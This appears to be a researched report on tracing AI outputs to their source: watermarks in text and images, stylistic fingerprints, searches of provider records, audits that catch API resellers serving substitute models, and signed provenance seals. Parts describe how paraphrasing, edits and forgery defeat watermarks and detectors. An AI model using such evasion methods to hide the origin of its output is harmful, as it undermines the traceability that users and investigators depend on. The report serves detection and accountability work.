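Nemecek and colleagues ran a more direct test on the two open models. For 500 questions, they generated one answer with the watermark, one without it, and another unmarked answer from a different random starting point to measure how much two ordinary answers differ. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the starting point. Another AI model compared the answers without being told which were marked, and it rated most pairs a tie. The marked answers' overall win rate was 50.1% for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, where 50% would mean no preference.

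The results for code were less uniform. Across 364 programming problems, 61.8% of Gemma's programs passed their tests with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with the watermark, which was more than chance would explain. The detector did little better than guessing at recognising watermarked code, and between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

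This evidence rebuts the complaint for prose, at least for the published method. For code, one of two models lost three points, a small drop that a programmer could still reasonably care about. The test also doesn't settle the question for Claude. Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't published its exact settings, and users can't switch the mark off to compare. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by releasing pairs of answers with and without the mark. Nemecek and colleagues think this would be a small burden on the company.

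A watermark with a fixed key makes repeated answers to the same question more alike, even when no single answer gets worse. Someone who asks for 20 slogans in 20 separate chats may get less variety, although the difference would be hard to notice in any one chat.

### Could a text watermark name the model version?

An investigator who knows that Claude was involved may still need to know which of the 19 models was used. Anthropic could identify the model by giving each one its own key and testing a passage against every key. Its reference to "our key" suggests that the models share one, but outsiders cannot check this.

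Separate keys would make detection harder. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*, a guide to the open-source version, each configuration needs its own trained detector. More detectors also mean more false alarms. If 19 independent detectors each flagged 1% of unmarked texts, about 17% of unmarked texts would set off at least one of them. Anthropic could make each detector stricter, but would then miss more of Claude's output.

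The company could use the same method with a separate key for each customer. It could then find out who had requested a text by checking which key matched, without adding anything to the text. Anthropic says its mark doesn't identify users. Nemecek and colleagues consider this consistent with the published method, but they stress that no outside test can confirm it.

Another approach is to hide a short message in the text, such as a model number. The published SynthID-Text has no message, and its detector returns only a score. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) adds a message by giving each candidate word a separate score of 0 or 1 for every bit of the message. The software then favours words whose scores match those bits. A detector with the key reads each bit by taking a majority vote over the whole text.

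Sixteen bits would be enough for a basic registry. Eight bits can identify 256 companies, more than the roughly 190 organisations that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the other eight can identify 256 model versions for each company. Gloaguen and colleagues measured how often watermarking methods recovered an entire message from about 300 tokens. They tested only methods designed to leave the model's token probabilities unchanged on average.

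| Message length | Possible messages | Whole message recovered by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 78% |
| 32 bits | About 4.3 billion | 0.3% |
| 64 bits | About 18 quintillion | 0% |

Recovery falls so steeply because one wrong bit makes the whole message wrong. If a detector read each bit correctly 95% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all 16 bits right in 44% of texts and all 32 in only 19%. Also, the method that reached 78% tries every possible message, which takes too long for 32 bits. The next best method recovered 42% of the 16-bit messages.

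Even these rates are for unedited text. In a test with 32-bit messages, recovery fell to almost nothing for every method once 10% of the words had changed. Recovery can improve if the watermark is allowed to affect the writing more, but that would revive the dispute about quality.

A false model number could do more harm than a missing one. Many of these methods will read a message from any text, even text without a watermark, so a person's own essay could appear to come from a particular model. Some of the bits can act as a check, like the check digit in a vehicle identification number. But using eight of the 16 bits this way would leave only eight for the company and version, and about one in 256 unmarked texts would still pass the check.

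A company that only wanted to distinguish its own models would need fewer bits. Five bits could number all 19 Claude models, and such a short message should be easier to recover. If someone has edited the text, though, the company's logs are a more promising way to identify the version that produced it.

### Pictures, video and sound

Google adds its watermark for pictures, SynthID-Image, after a picture has been generated. One neural network, the encoder, makes slight changes to the picture, and another, the decoder, looks for them (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, *SynthID-Image*, 2025). Google trains the pair on pictures that it crops, compresses or recolours after the encoder has marked them, so that the watermark will survive such edits. The training also limits how visible the watermark can be. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

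The encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with any image generator. Gowal and colleagues considered this better than building a separate mark into each model, which would require many detectors. The watermark can instead carry a message that distinguishes the models.

Their published tests cover SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. They marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of everyday change, such as rotation, cropping, compression and added text. With each change at its most severe and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the decoder found 99.72% of the marks. At those rates, it would miss 28 of 10,000 marked pictures and wrongly flag 10 of 10,000 unmarked ones. The best of the seven other systems they tested found about 83%. SynthID-O did worst on pictures with several changes at once, where it found 98.06%.

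These are Google's own results, and other researchers cannot freely repeat them because SynthID-O is available only through partnerships. The tests also measure accidental damage. Gowal and colleagues do not think perfect security against deliberate removal or forgery is possible, and aim to make such attacks difficult and expensive.

Still, there is good reason to expect watermarks to work better in pictures than in text. A 512-by-512-pixel picture has 262,144 pixels, and the encoder can adjust nearly all of them slightly. In a 200-word passage, the model has no real choice about many of the words.

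SynthID-O can store a 136-bit message, far more than a registry would need to identify a company and model version. The decoder read 98.07% of the bits correctly under the most severe changes, but only 89.46% when several changes were combined, which would leave about 14 of the 136 bits wrong. A company could use the spare bits to repeat or protect a short model number, which might then be readable even when the full message was not.

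A message also matters because OpenAI now puts SynthID watermarks in its pictures too, so finding one is no longer enough to attribute a picture to Google. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that its checker would look for a SynthID watermark "originating from OpenAI". Gowal and colleagues describe using messages to tell customers of a shared watermark apart. The checker probably uses this method to distinguish OpenAI's pictures from Google's.

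Watermarks in pictures also need long-term maintenance. Google can improve its decoder, but it can't change the pattern in pictures that people have already saved. Each new encoder therefore adds another version for the decoder to recognise, and a weakness in an old encoder remains in every picture it marked. A registry that listed watermarks would need to keep entries for old versions as long as the pictures they marked were circulating.

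SynthID also covers video and sound. In both, the software can add the mark while the model is still generating, so the user doesn't have to wait until the end. Partly marked files are also more common in these media. If someone puts five seconds of generated footage into a ten-minute film, a detector has to find the marked part without attributing the whole film to the model. Gowal and colleagues list this as a problem that still needs work.

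## Can the source of an unmarked output be found?

Many AI outputs reach people without a readable mark. An investigator can still look for the unintended traits that make up a model fingerprint, or ask a provider to search its stored outputs for a match. In recent tests, fingerprints recognised text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but almost never identified the version of a recent model. A search of stored outputs can be more specific, but only the company that stored them can run it.

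### Telling five chat models apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 texts from each. They used 10,000 texts per model to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. The classifier then identified which of the five models had written each remaining text with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

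Much of the evidence lay in word choice. A classifier was still 88.9% accurate after the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words of each text. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly" and "such as", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". Layout also helped identify the source, with 73.1% accuracy when only headings, lists, bold type and similar formatting were left.

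Models can write differently even when developers build them in nearly the same way. For *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models from scratch while gradually removing differences in size and settings. They found that the order of the training data has a relatively strong influence on a model's writing.

Sun and colleagues also had another AI model rewrite the texts. Accuracy was 91.4% on paraphrases and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries. But they trained a new classifier for each kind of rewriting, using thousands of texts rewritten the same way, whereas an investigator with one suspicious paragraph rarely knows how someone has edited it. Closely related models were also harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing.

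### Rewording and new versions

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested one model from each of eight families, using answers to 799 prompts. Their classifier identified the source of 81.4% of the original texts and 71.9% after another model had fully paraphrased them. When they also removed the formatting, the punctuation, and some words at the beginning and end, accuracy fell to 55.9%, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. The same approach distinguished between two related Llama models with 61% to 72% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%.

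Attribution becomes less accurate when providers release new model versions, even if nobody edits the text. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, collected short texts from four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, and trained only on the oldest version. For each family, they adapted a small language model to predict that family's writing, then checked which of the five predicted a new passage best. This method identified the right family for 99.7% of texts from the versions it was trained on, but for 84.3% of texts from newer versions. When the subject area was also unfamiliar, accuracy fell to 74.3%. The method of Sun and colleagues started at almost the same accuracy and fell to 65.3%. A classifier therefore needs new samples each time a provider updates its models.

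Classifiers of this kind choose from a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) instead asked leading AI models to say who had written a text, with no list, web access or special training. To test attribution to a provider and version, they used stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, and Claude Fable 5.2 did best. The first row of the table comes from a separate test of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a much larger collection.

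| Level of attribution | Result |
|---|---|
| Some AI | Found 97% of texts written entirely by AI, and wrongly flagged 1 of 9,687 by people |
| Provider, if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | 99.8% correct |
| Provider, if one of the other eight | 35.1% correct |
| Model version | 10.7% correct |
| Model version, if released in 2026 | 1 of 1,792 correct |

For the insulin paragraph, such a test might well give "Anthropic" as the source, but not "Opus 5.5". The models tend to name an older version from the right company, probably because newer versions hardly appear in their training data.

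Even an attribution to Anthropic is less certain than the table suggests. Fable 5.2 and the two next-best models attributed at least 89% of texts from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. This fits reports that their developers trained them on Claude's outputs, although similar style alone does not prove that one model descends from another. If a forum received 100 texts from Claude and 100 from Kimi K3, about 189 would be attributed to Claude, and only 53% of those attributions would be correct.

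### When the true source is not on the list

Sun and colleagues' main test used a closed set, in which the true source is always one of the candidates. In practice, investigators usually face an open set, in which the text may come from a model that the classifier was not trained on.

A classifier that has no way to answer "none of these" will attribute every text to one of its candidate models, even when another model wrote it. Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish five models and is 97% accurate on their texts. If it is given 400 texts from those models and 600 from others, it will name the right source for 388 and a wrong one for 612, including all 600 from the other models. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of the candidates, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's texts to GPT-4o.

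Adding candidates reduces the problem, but each one is another model to confuse with the true source. If every wrong candidate had a 0.75% chance of looking more likely than the right one, the right one would rank first 97% of the time with four wrong candidates, 47% with 99, and less than 0.1% with 999. This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the confusions as independent, whereas real classifiers learn to distinguish their particular candidates. But they need samples from every model to do so, and new models keep making the list incomplete. China's register of generative AI services alone grew by about 11 entries a week in the first ten months of 2026.

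A classifier can also answer "unknown". *Face-trace* (Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini, 2026) describes one for synthetic faces. The classifier named the right generator for 96.73% of pictures from generators it had learned. It was much less accurate at deciding whether a picture came from a known generator, averaging 71.25% across known and unknown generators, where guessing would give 50%.

Their system then sorts the rejected pictures into groups that seem to share a source. It put about 88% of the pictures in a group made up mostly of pictures from the same generator. An investigator could use this to link two fake profile photographs to one tool without knowing which tool it was.

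### Pictures and 3D objects

Pictures contain more traces of their source than text does, but sharing them can destroy those traces. *ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested existing methods on pictures from 31 generators, including 14 commercial ones. The best method identified the right generator for 97.5% of unaltered pictures. Moderate JPEG compression, which many websites apply to save space, cut one method's accuracy from 96.8% to 16.0% but another's only from 97.2% to 96.1%. A method's reported accuracy therefore means little for a given picture unless the test included the changes that picture has gone through.

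Accuracy also depends on whether the classifier has trained on similar subjects. A standard image classifier got 89.7% right after training on all ten kinds of subject in the collection. When trained on only cats, only human faces or only bedrooms and tested on other subjects, it averaged 22.1%. It had apparently learned how each generator depicts particular subjects more than the features common to all of that generator's pictures.

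*Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) points out that retraining a classifier for each new generator is impractical, and that providers of closed models may supply few samples. One alternative is to compare an image with a small set of reference images from each source. A new generator can then be covered by adding a set of its images.

Another approach is to test whether a picture came from one particular generator. Many image generators work on a compressed form of the picture and include an autoencoder, which converts between this form and pixels. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, run a suspect picture through a generator's autoencoder twice and measure how much fine and coarse detail changes each time. Pictures from that generator tend to change in a characteristic way.

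They tested this on seven generators, with pictures that they had compressed, blurred, cropped or otherwise altered. Given one picture from the target generator and one from elsewhere, the method ranked them correctly 88% of the time if it had reference pictures only from the target, and 97% if it also had some from the rivals. The best earlier method was right 82% of the time. Results were similar after the pictures had passed through three social platforms. But ranking two pictures is easier than deciding whether a single picture came from the target. Average precision, which reflects how many of the highest-scoring pictures really come from the target, was between 0.63 and 0.86. The method also requires the autoencoder, so outsiders can use it for open-weight models but would need the provider's help for a closed one.

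3D objects have traces that a single picture cannot show. For example, the back of a generated chair may not quite match its front. In *Who Generated This 3D Asset?*, Ma, Liang and Tao (2026) combined several views of each object with measurements of its shape, and identified the correct generator from 22 candidates 97.22% of the time. With fewer than five training samples per generator, accuracy was 77.17%, which is encouraging for attributing objects from newly released tools. Their main tests varied the training data and text prompts and mixed in scans of real objects, but did not cover edited objects, although a game designer would normally edit an object after generating it.

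### Searching a provider's records

A provider that keeps its outputs can search them for the text itself instead of looking for signs of its style. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that providers store every output and compare suspicious texts with the whole collection. The provider finds the most similar stored text and reports a match if the similarity is above a chosen limit. An unaltered copy always matches. A paraphrase usually keeps the meaning and many of the words, so the original should still be the most similar text in the database.

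In a test with 15 million stored texts, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in one collection and 80.4% in another, while wrongly matching 1% of human-written texts. The search was somewhat more reliable with a smaller database of one million texts, where the figures were 98.3% and 90.0%. Nobody appears to have published a test on the billions of outputs that a popular chatbot produces.

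Length matters less for the search than for a watermark. The search found under a quarter of passages cut to 20 words, but its results stopped improving at around 50 words. An 80-word paragraph about insulin is therefore long enough to search for.

Repeated rewording is harder to handle. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a study which found that five rounds of rewording could reduce the accuracy of such searches by 75%, though it was unclear whether the final texts kept their original meaning.

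A provider could store all of its chatbot's outputs without serious difficulty. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that all of ChatGPT's outputs would take up 5 terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. With the same storage per token, a chatbot that gave 500 million answers of 500 tokens each day would need about 38 terabytes a month, which is little for a company with its own data centres. Krishna and colleagues also estimated that searching a month of ChatGPT's outputs would take 130 seconds on a laptop, and a provider could divide the work among many machines. A teacher checking an essay could shorten the search further by limiting it to the weeks when students were writing it.

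Access and cooperation are harder to arrange. Each provider can search only its own records, so someone with an unexplained text may have to ask many companies. False matches also add up across providers, as they do across watermark detectors. If ten providers each wrongly matched 1% of essays that students had written themselves, nearly 10% of those essays would match at least one provider's records. No provider has a record of what people generate with open-weight models on their own computers.

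To protect other users' privacy, Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers answer queries only from trusted users, and only with yes or no. This withholds the stored text, which is the best evidence that a match is real. Anyone who could compare it with the text in question could see whether the two share six unusual sentences or just a topic.

Even a perfect match can mislead, because a model's output may be text that someone else wrote. If a model recites the Gettysburg Address, Lincoln's words enter the database as the model's output. Krishna and colleagues recommend also searching the model's training data to catch such cases. The same confusion could arise when a writer has a chatbot correct the commas in an article, unless the provider also keeps the writer's request.

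### Leads and findings

A model fingerprint is most useful for deciding which provider to ask first. If analysis suggests that Claude wrote the insulin paragraph, an investigator could ask Anthropic to search its records, then try the app's maker and the developers of models that resemble Claude. A wrong guess at this stage wastes some time but harms nobody.

The same result should not settle a dispute on its own, because its error rate depends on which models could have written the text, and usually nobody knows that. Occasionally other evidence narrows the possibilities. If an office computer could reach only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the choice would be between two models, for which Sun and colleagues measured 99.3% accuracy. A fingerprint could then reasonably support a finding if the text was similar to those in the test and nobody had reworded it. Attributing a text to a recent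 model version by its style is too unreliable even for a lead.

A long, nearly word-for-word match in a provider's records is much stronger evidence than a match with a heavily reworded text, especially if the record shows the time, account and model version. It could support a finding about which system produced the text, once someone has ruled out quotation and light editing. A match with a heavily reworded text is better treated as a lead.

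Failing to find a match proves as little as failing to find a watermark, especially if the provider deletes old records. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a provider facing a lawsuit over harmful text could use its database to show that its model did not write the text. The other side would have to trust that the provider had kept every output and searched all of them.

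## Can a provider prove which model answered?

A provider can sign a statement of which model produced an answer. It can support this with special hardware, a mathematical proof or an outside check, but customers rarely get any of these. According to *NanoZK* (2026), a paper on such proofs, only contracts deter providers from quietly running a cheaper model than the one they sell.

### Paying for one model and getting another

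The maker of the app that wrote the insulin paragraph pays for Claude Opus 5.5 and receives plain text. If the maker bought access through a gateway, a service that resells many companies' models through one connection, the gateway could send some requests to a cheaper model and still charge for Opus. A company that hosts an open-weight model could also run a compressed copy, which needs less memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the reason for a substitution may be harmless, such as when a busy service sends requests to a version with spare capacity.

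Either way, the app's records would name the wrong model. If the paragraph gave a dangerous temperature, an investigator who trusted those records would look for the fault in Opus 5.5 and miss other apps that used the model that actually wrote it.

Asking a model what it is doesn't prove which model answered. When Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models, the answers gave at most the model's family and developer. Their attempts to learn a model's size or whether it was compressed succeeded less than 5% of the time.

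### Testing a service from outside

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from commercial services and from trusted copies of the same models, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same source. A model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so one mismatch means little. Their test instead counts how often two answers have the same text in the same position. With whole words and only two answers from each source, it might look like this:

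| Source | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | in a cool bag | in a cool pouch |
| Service | use a cool box | use a cold box |

The two trusted answers match each other in three positions, and so do the two answers from the service. But a trusted answer and a service answer match in only 1.5 positions on average. The score is therefore 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. If both sets came from the same model, answers would match about as often across the sets as within them, and the score would be close to 0.

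To judge whether a score is too high to be chance, an auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, recalculating the score each time. This needs far more than four answers. Gao and colleagues used an average of ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts. In simulations, the test detected changes such as compression about 77% of the time. It also detected an older kind of watermark, so a host that watermarked a model's text to help attribution could look like one that had swapped the model.

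"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 endpoints, the addresses at which a service offers a particular model, in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, all of which served versions of Meta's Llama. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those produced by Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but its answers also varied less than Meta's, which could come from different settings rather than a swapped model. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. Together AI's endpoints all passed, but the paper states that no company saw the results before publication.

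Cai and colleagues then found that trained classifiers did no better than chance at telling a compressed model's text from the original's. The test from *Model Equality Testing* also did no better than chance when a service used a compressed copy for only one answer in five.

Audits of resellers have found larger discrepancies. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on answers from official services and applied it to ten unnamed commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. The classifier recognised 97% of OpenAI's own GPT-5 answers. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5. For four of them, the classifier recognised at least 92% of the answers as GPT-5, but for two others it recognised 35% and 13%.

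*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that serve people who cannot afford or reach the official services. The study found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. It tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed to match the model they advertised. In a trial with known models, the same method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, so the expected number of false alarms among 24 endpoints is less than one.

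Two of the services sold a model labeled "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But in four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the right family, which would save the seller little or no money. The researchers treat a match as evidence of a model's identity, not proof. A match also didn't guarantee quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its name at all three services but answered only about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google.

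### Honest services differ too

The same model can behave differently at two honest companies because they use different chips, software or settings, so a difference in behaviour does not prove fraud. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, identify models by asking them for random numbers, since each model produces some numbers more often than others. Their live audit compared 15 pairs of providers that sold the same model and flagged 14 of the pairs. The researchers attribute the differences to compression and to the software that runs the chips.

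Services also change over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a single letter to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the possible next tokens. They found 37 suspected unannounced changes at 29 endpoints. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it works only where the service reveals those probabilities, and only 23% of endpoints on the large gateway OpenRouter did. It also cannot distinguish a new model from new software. A registry that listed dated model versions could still use this method to find companies that don't report changes.

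*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed to ignore honest variation. The auditor runs the claimed model on each answer and calculates how improbable the answer is. A different setting shifts the scores of all the answers together, while an occasional substitute model produces a few outliers. The test corrects for the common shift and counts the outliers that remain.

With 200 requests, the *API-TAIL* test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 7% of the time. When a substitute model gave 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Two older tests, including the one from *Model Equality Testing*, never detected the substitute in the main comparison after the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same honest variation. However, in one combination the substitute was the previous release of the same model,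 and *API-TAIL* never detected it, even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, so the app's maker could not use the test to check for Claude.

All of these audits describe how a service behaves over many requests. None can show which model wrote one particular paragraph.

### A signed claim with every answer

Flores (2026), in *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes attaching a signed claim to each answer. The document, from August 2026, is an internet draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Its model is email, where mail servers sign messages and the owner of a domain can publish how receivers should treat unsigned ones. The design has three parts:

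- The company that serves the answer signs the exact text together with the model's name, its own name and the time. Flores calls this a seal.
- A public register lists each company's keys, models and web addresses. The organisation that runs the register signs the whole list.
- A record under the company's own domain name points to its entry in the register and declares whether the company signs every answer.

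Flores uses "provider" to mean whoever runs the model and serves its answers. For the insulin paragraph, this would probably be Amazon, so the seal would be Amazon's claim, not Anthropic's, that the model was Opus 5.5.

Suppose instead that the app buys answers directly from the company behind the hypothetical model Heron, which has declared that it signs everything. The app asks for a paragraph, and the answer arrives at 14:30:03 with a seal. The app's software then makes these checks in order:

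1. It finds the Heron company's entry in the register. It uses the name of the company it meant to contact, not the name in the seal, because an impostor's seal could point to the impostor's own valid entry.
2. It confirms that the entry is still active.
3. It confirms that there is a seal.
4. It reads the signing time, 14:30:02. Flores recommends rejecting a seal more than an hour old or more than five minutes in the future.
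5. It takes the company's public key from the entry and checks the signature against the text, model name and time.
6. It confirms that the company's entry includes this version of Heron.
7. It confirms that the answer came from one of the company's listed addresses.

The software can now attribute the paragraph to the company and record which version the company named.

Suppose the app buys Heron through a reseller, which saves money by answering from a cheaper model. The reseller doesn't have the Heron company's private key, so it can't sign the cheaper model's text. A seal copied from a genuine answer would fail the fifth check because the text is different. An answer with no seal would fail the third check, but only because the company has promised to sign everything. Without that promise, a missing seal wouldn't show that anything was wrong. Even an honest reseller's answers would fail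 the seventh check unless the Heron company had listed the reseller's address.

An attacker trying to make the app accept a forged register entry would need to control both the company's domain and the register's signing key, which different organisations hold. Recovering from a stolen company key is harder. Once the register marks a key as retired, every answer signed with it becomes invalid, including the genuine ones, as happened to the certificates of DigiNotar's honest customers in 2011.

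The most important limit, which Flores states himself, is that a valid seal shows only that the company claimed Heron wrote the text. If the company ran a cheaper model and signed the answer as Heron's, all seven checks would still succeed. But the customer would have a signed false statement, which would be useful in court if an audit or a former employee later exposed the substitution.

The draft is also a long way from use. Justin Philip Flores, who founded a software firm in Kathmandu according to CircleID's *Justin Philip Flores*, submitted it on his own, and the IETF has not adopted it. Four days after publishing the draft, he reissued it under a new name, *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*. He has written software that makes the checks, but he had to include a mock company to sign the answers. No register of this kind operates, he knew of no provider that signed its responses,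 and the draft leaves open who would run the register.

Other individuals have submitted competing formats to the IETF. *The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026) describes another signed receipt for AI outputs. The June draft *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026) reports that its signed receipts are already in commercial use, which conflicts with Flores's impression that nobody signs. If several formats stay in use, customers' software will have to support each of them.

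### Evidence that the model ran

Three other methods go beyond the company's word, but each still requires trust in someone.

| Method | What it shows about an answer | Whom the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed claim | The company stated that a named model produced it | The company |
| Hardware attestation | It came from approved software and weights with a known hash | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever published the hash |
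| Cryptographic proof | It follows from running particular weights on the request | Whoever linked those weights to the model's name |
| Recomputation | The named model could plausibly have produced it | The auditor who repeats the calculation |

With hardware attestation, the host runs the model in a protected part of the chip that the host's staff cannot alter. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The customer then compares this hash with a published one. Anthropic could publish a hash for Opus 5.5 without releasing the weights, and a registry would be a natural place to keep it. The customer would still rely on Anthropic to publish the right hash, but the host could no longer swap the model unnoticed.

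Outsiders would also need to inspect the software, since a program could load the right weights and then take its answers from somewhere else. Cai and colleagues therefore think the method needs open-source components. It also depends on providers buying suitable chips and agreeing to offer the service.

The slowdown from this protection seems modest. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the protection. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced output from 971 tokens a second to 943, or about 3%. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%. These figures date from 2025 and come from a small model. The largest models run across many chips, which also have to exchange data securely, so the slowdown could be greater.

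A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, the company shows that running a set of weights on a given input produces the output, without revealing the weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that the usual version proves only that some weights of the declared design produce that output, not that they are the weights of the model in the contract. To prevent a substitution, the developer could publish a code derived from the genuine weights in advance, and each proof would have to refer to it.

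The main obstacle is how long a proof takes. In 2022 researchers needed 41 minutes to prove a single result from a small image-recognition model, according to Gao and colleagues. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a later system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and that the customer can check the proof in about two seconds. With 13 billion parameters, zkLLM needs 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to make the proof. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate from an earlier work, TOPLOC, which extrapolates from those figures that an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. This assumes separate work for every token, and proving the whole answer at once might be much faster. But even several minutes is too long for a chatbot, and today's leading models have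 far more than 13 billion parameters.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a faster alternative to a full proof. The company commits to a record of the model's internal calculations, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and the customer checks randomly chosen parts of it in about 12 milliseconds. The method loses some certainty because it assumes that one model's internal calculations can be distinguished from another's. That assumption is less well supported than the mathematics of a full proof, but the method's speed makes it much more practical for everyday use.

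In recomputation, an auditor who has the model's weights runs the same request again. The two answers will seldom be identical. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to commercial services running two small models and to their own copies, with random word choice turned off, and the outputs never matched exactly. They suspect differences in chips and software. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the original answer is a likely one for that model, for example with the *API-TAIL* test. On models of about 30 billion parameters, one chip took eight minutes to run that test on 200 answers of up to 400 tokens.

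An auditor can save money by checking a sample of answers. If a company substituted a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, and each check were reliable, a check of 50 randomly chosen answers would miss the substitution only about 0.5% of the time. Real checks are less certain, so a suspicious answer would be a reason to look further. The auditor also has to choose the sample from ordinary customers' requests after the company has answered them. Otherwise, the company could treat the auditor's requests differently. Developers of closed models would have to let the auditor use their weights, and customers would have to share requests that may be private.

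Recomputation and signed claims would work well together. If a provider had already signed its answers, it could not replace them with better ones before an audit, and a failed check would contradict the claim it had signed. For most providers, combining them is probably a more realistic next step than full cryptographic proofs.

### When someone copies the text

These methods help whoever receives an answer directly. The app's maker has the request, the exact text and the signature. Once the editor changes a few words and pastes the paragraph into the magazine's website, the signature no longer matches. Even one extra space would break Flores's seal, which is sent in a part of the web response that readers never see.

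The reader with diabetes couldn't use the stronger methods either. Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs cover the original answer, not the edited one, and an auditor can't rerun the editor's request without knowing what it was. The app's maker could store the signed original and let the magazine publish it beside the edited paragraph, so that readers could compare the two. But the magazine might not want to show what its editor changed, and a dishonest publisher would leave the original out.

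A text watermark is more likely to survive the copying, but Anthropic's identifies only Claude. If the paragraph were long enough to carry a readable mark, an investigator could trace it to Anthropic, and the magazine could say which app it had used. The signed original in the app's records would show which model version the host claimed to have run. It would be better evidence than the host's own log, because the host could not quietly change a copy its customer holds.

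## How can an output be attributed to the wrong system?

A false attribution can result from a detector's error, a genuine mark that people misread, or deliberate deception. Suppose the travel magazine expands its insulin paragraph into a long article that gives a dangerous storage temperature, and an investigator's test finds Claude's watermark in it. Claude may well have written the article, but the investigator should rule out these other explanations first.

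| What happened | Who is harmed | What could clear it up |
|---|---|---|
| The wording matched the watermark's pattern by chance | The writer | Dated drafts, or a test of a longer passage |
| The system only edited someone's work | The writer | The original, and the request sent to the system |
| Someone forged the mark | The provider, and any user under suspicion | The provider's records of what its model wrote |
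| Someone misused the provider's signing key | The provider and its honest customers | Independent timestamps, and a log of what the key signed |
| The rightful key holder signed a false statement | Everyone who relied on it, and any company it wrongly named | An audit, or an outside test of the model |
| Someone copied the provider's name | The provider | A missing signature, if the provider signs everything |

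Copying a name takes no technical skill. Someone who wrote a defamatory post could add "written by Claude" to it, and Anthropic might have only its own records as evidence against the claim.

### Chance hits

Ordinary writing sometimes matches a watermark's pattern by chance. Suppose a publisher runs a million texts through a detector that finds 95% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The probability that a flagged text is actually watermarked then depends on how many of the million texts are watermarked.

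| | 1% of texts are marked | 0.1% of texts are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked texts | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct hits | 9,500 | 950 |
| False hits | 990 | 999 |
| Share of hits that are correct | 91% | 49% |

The difference matters for a mark that belongs to one company, because that company's text may be a small part of what a publisher receives.

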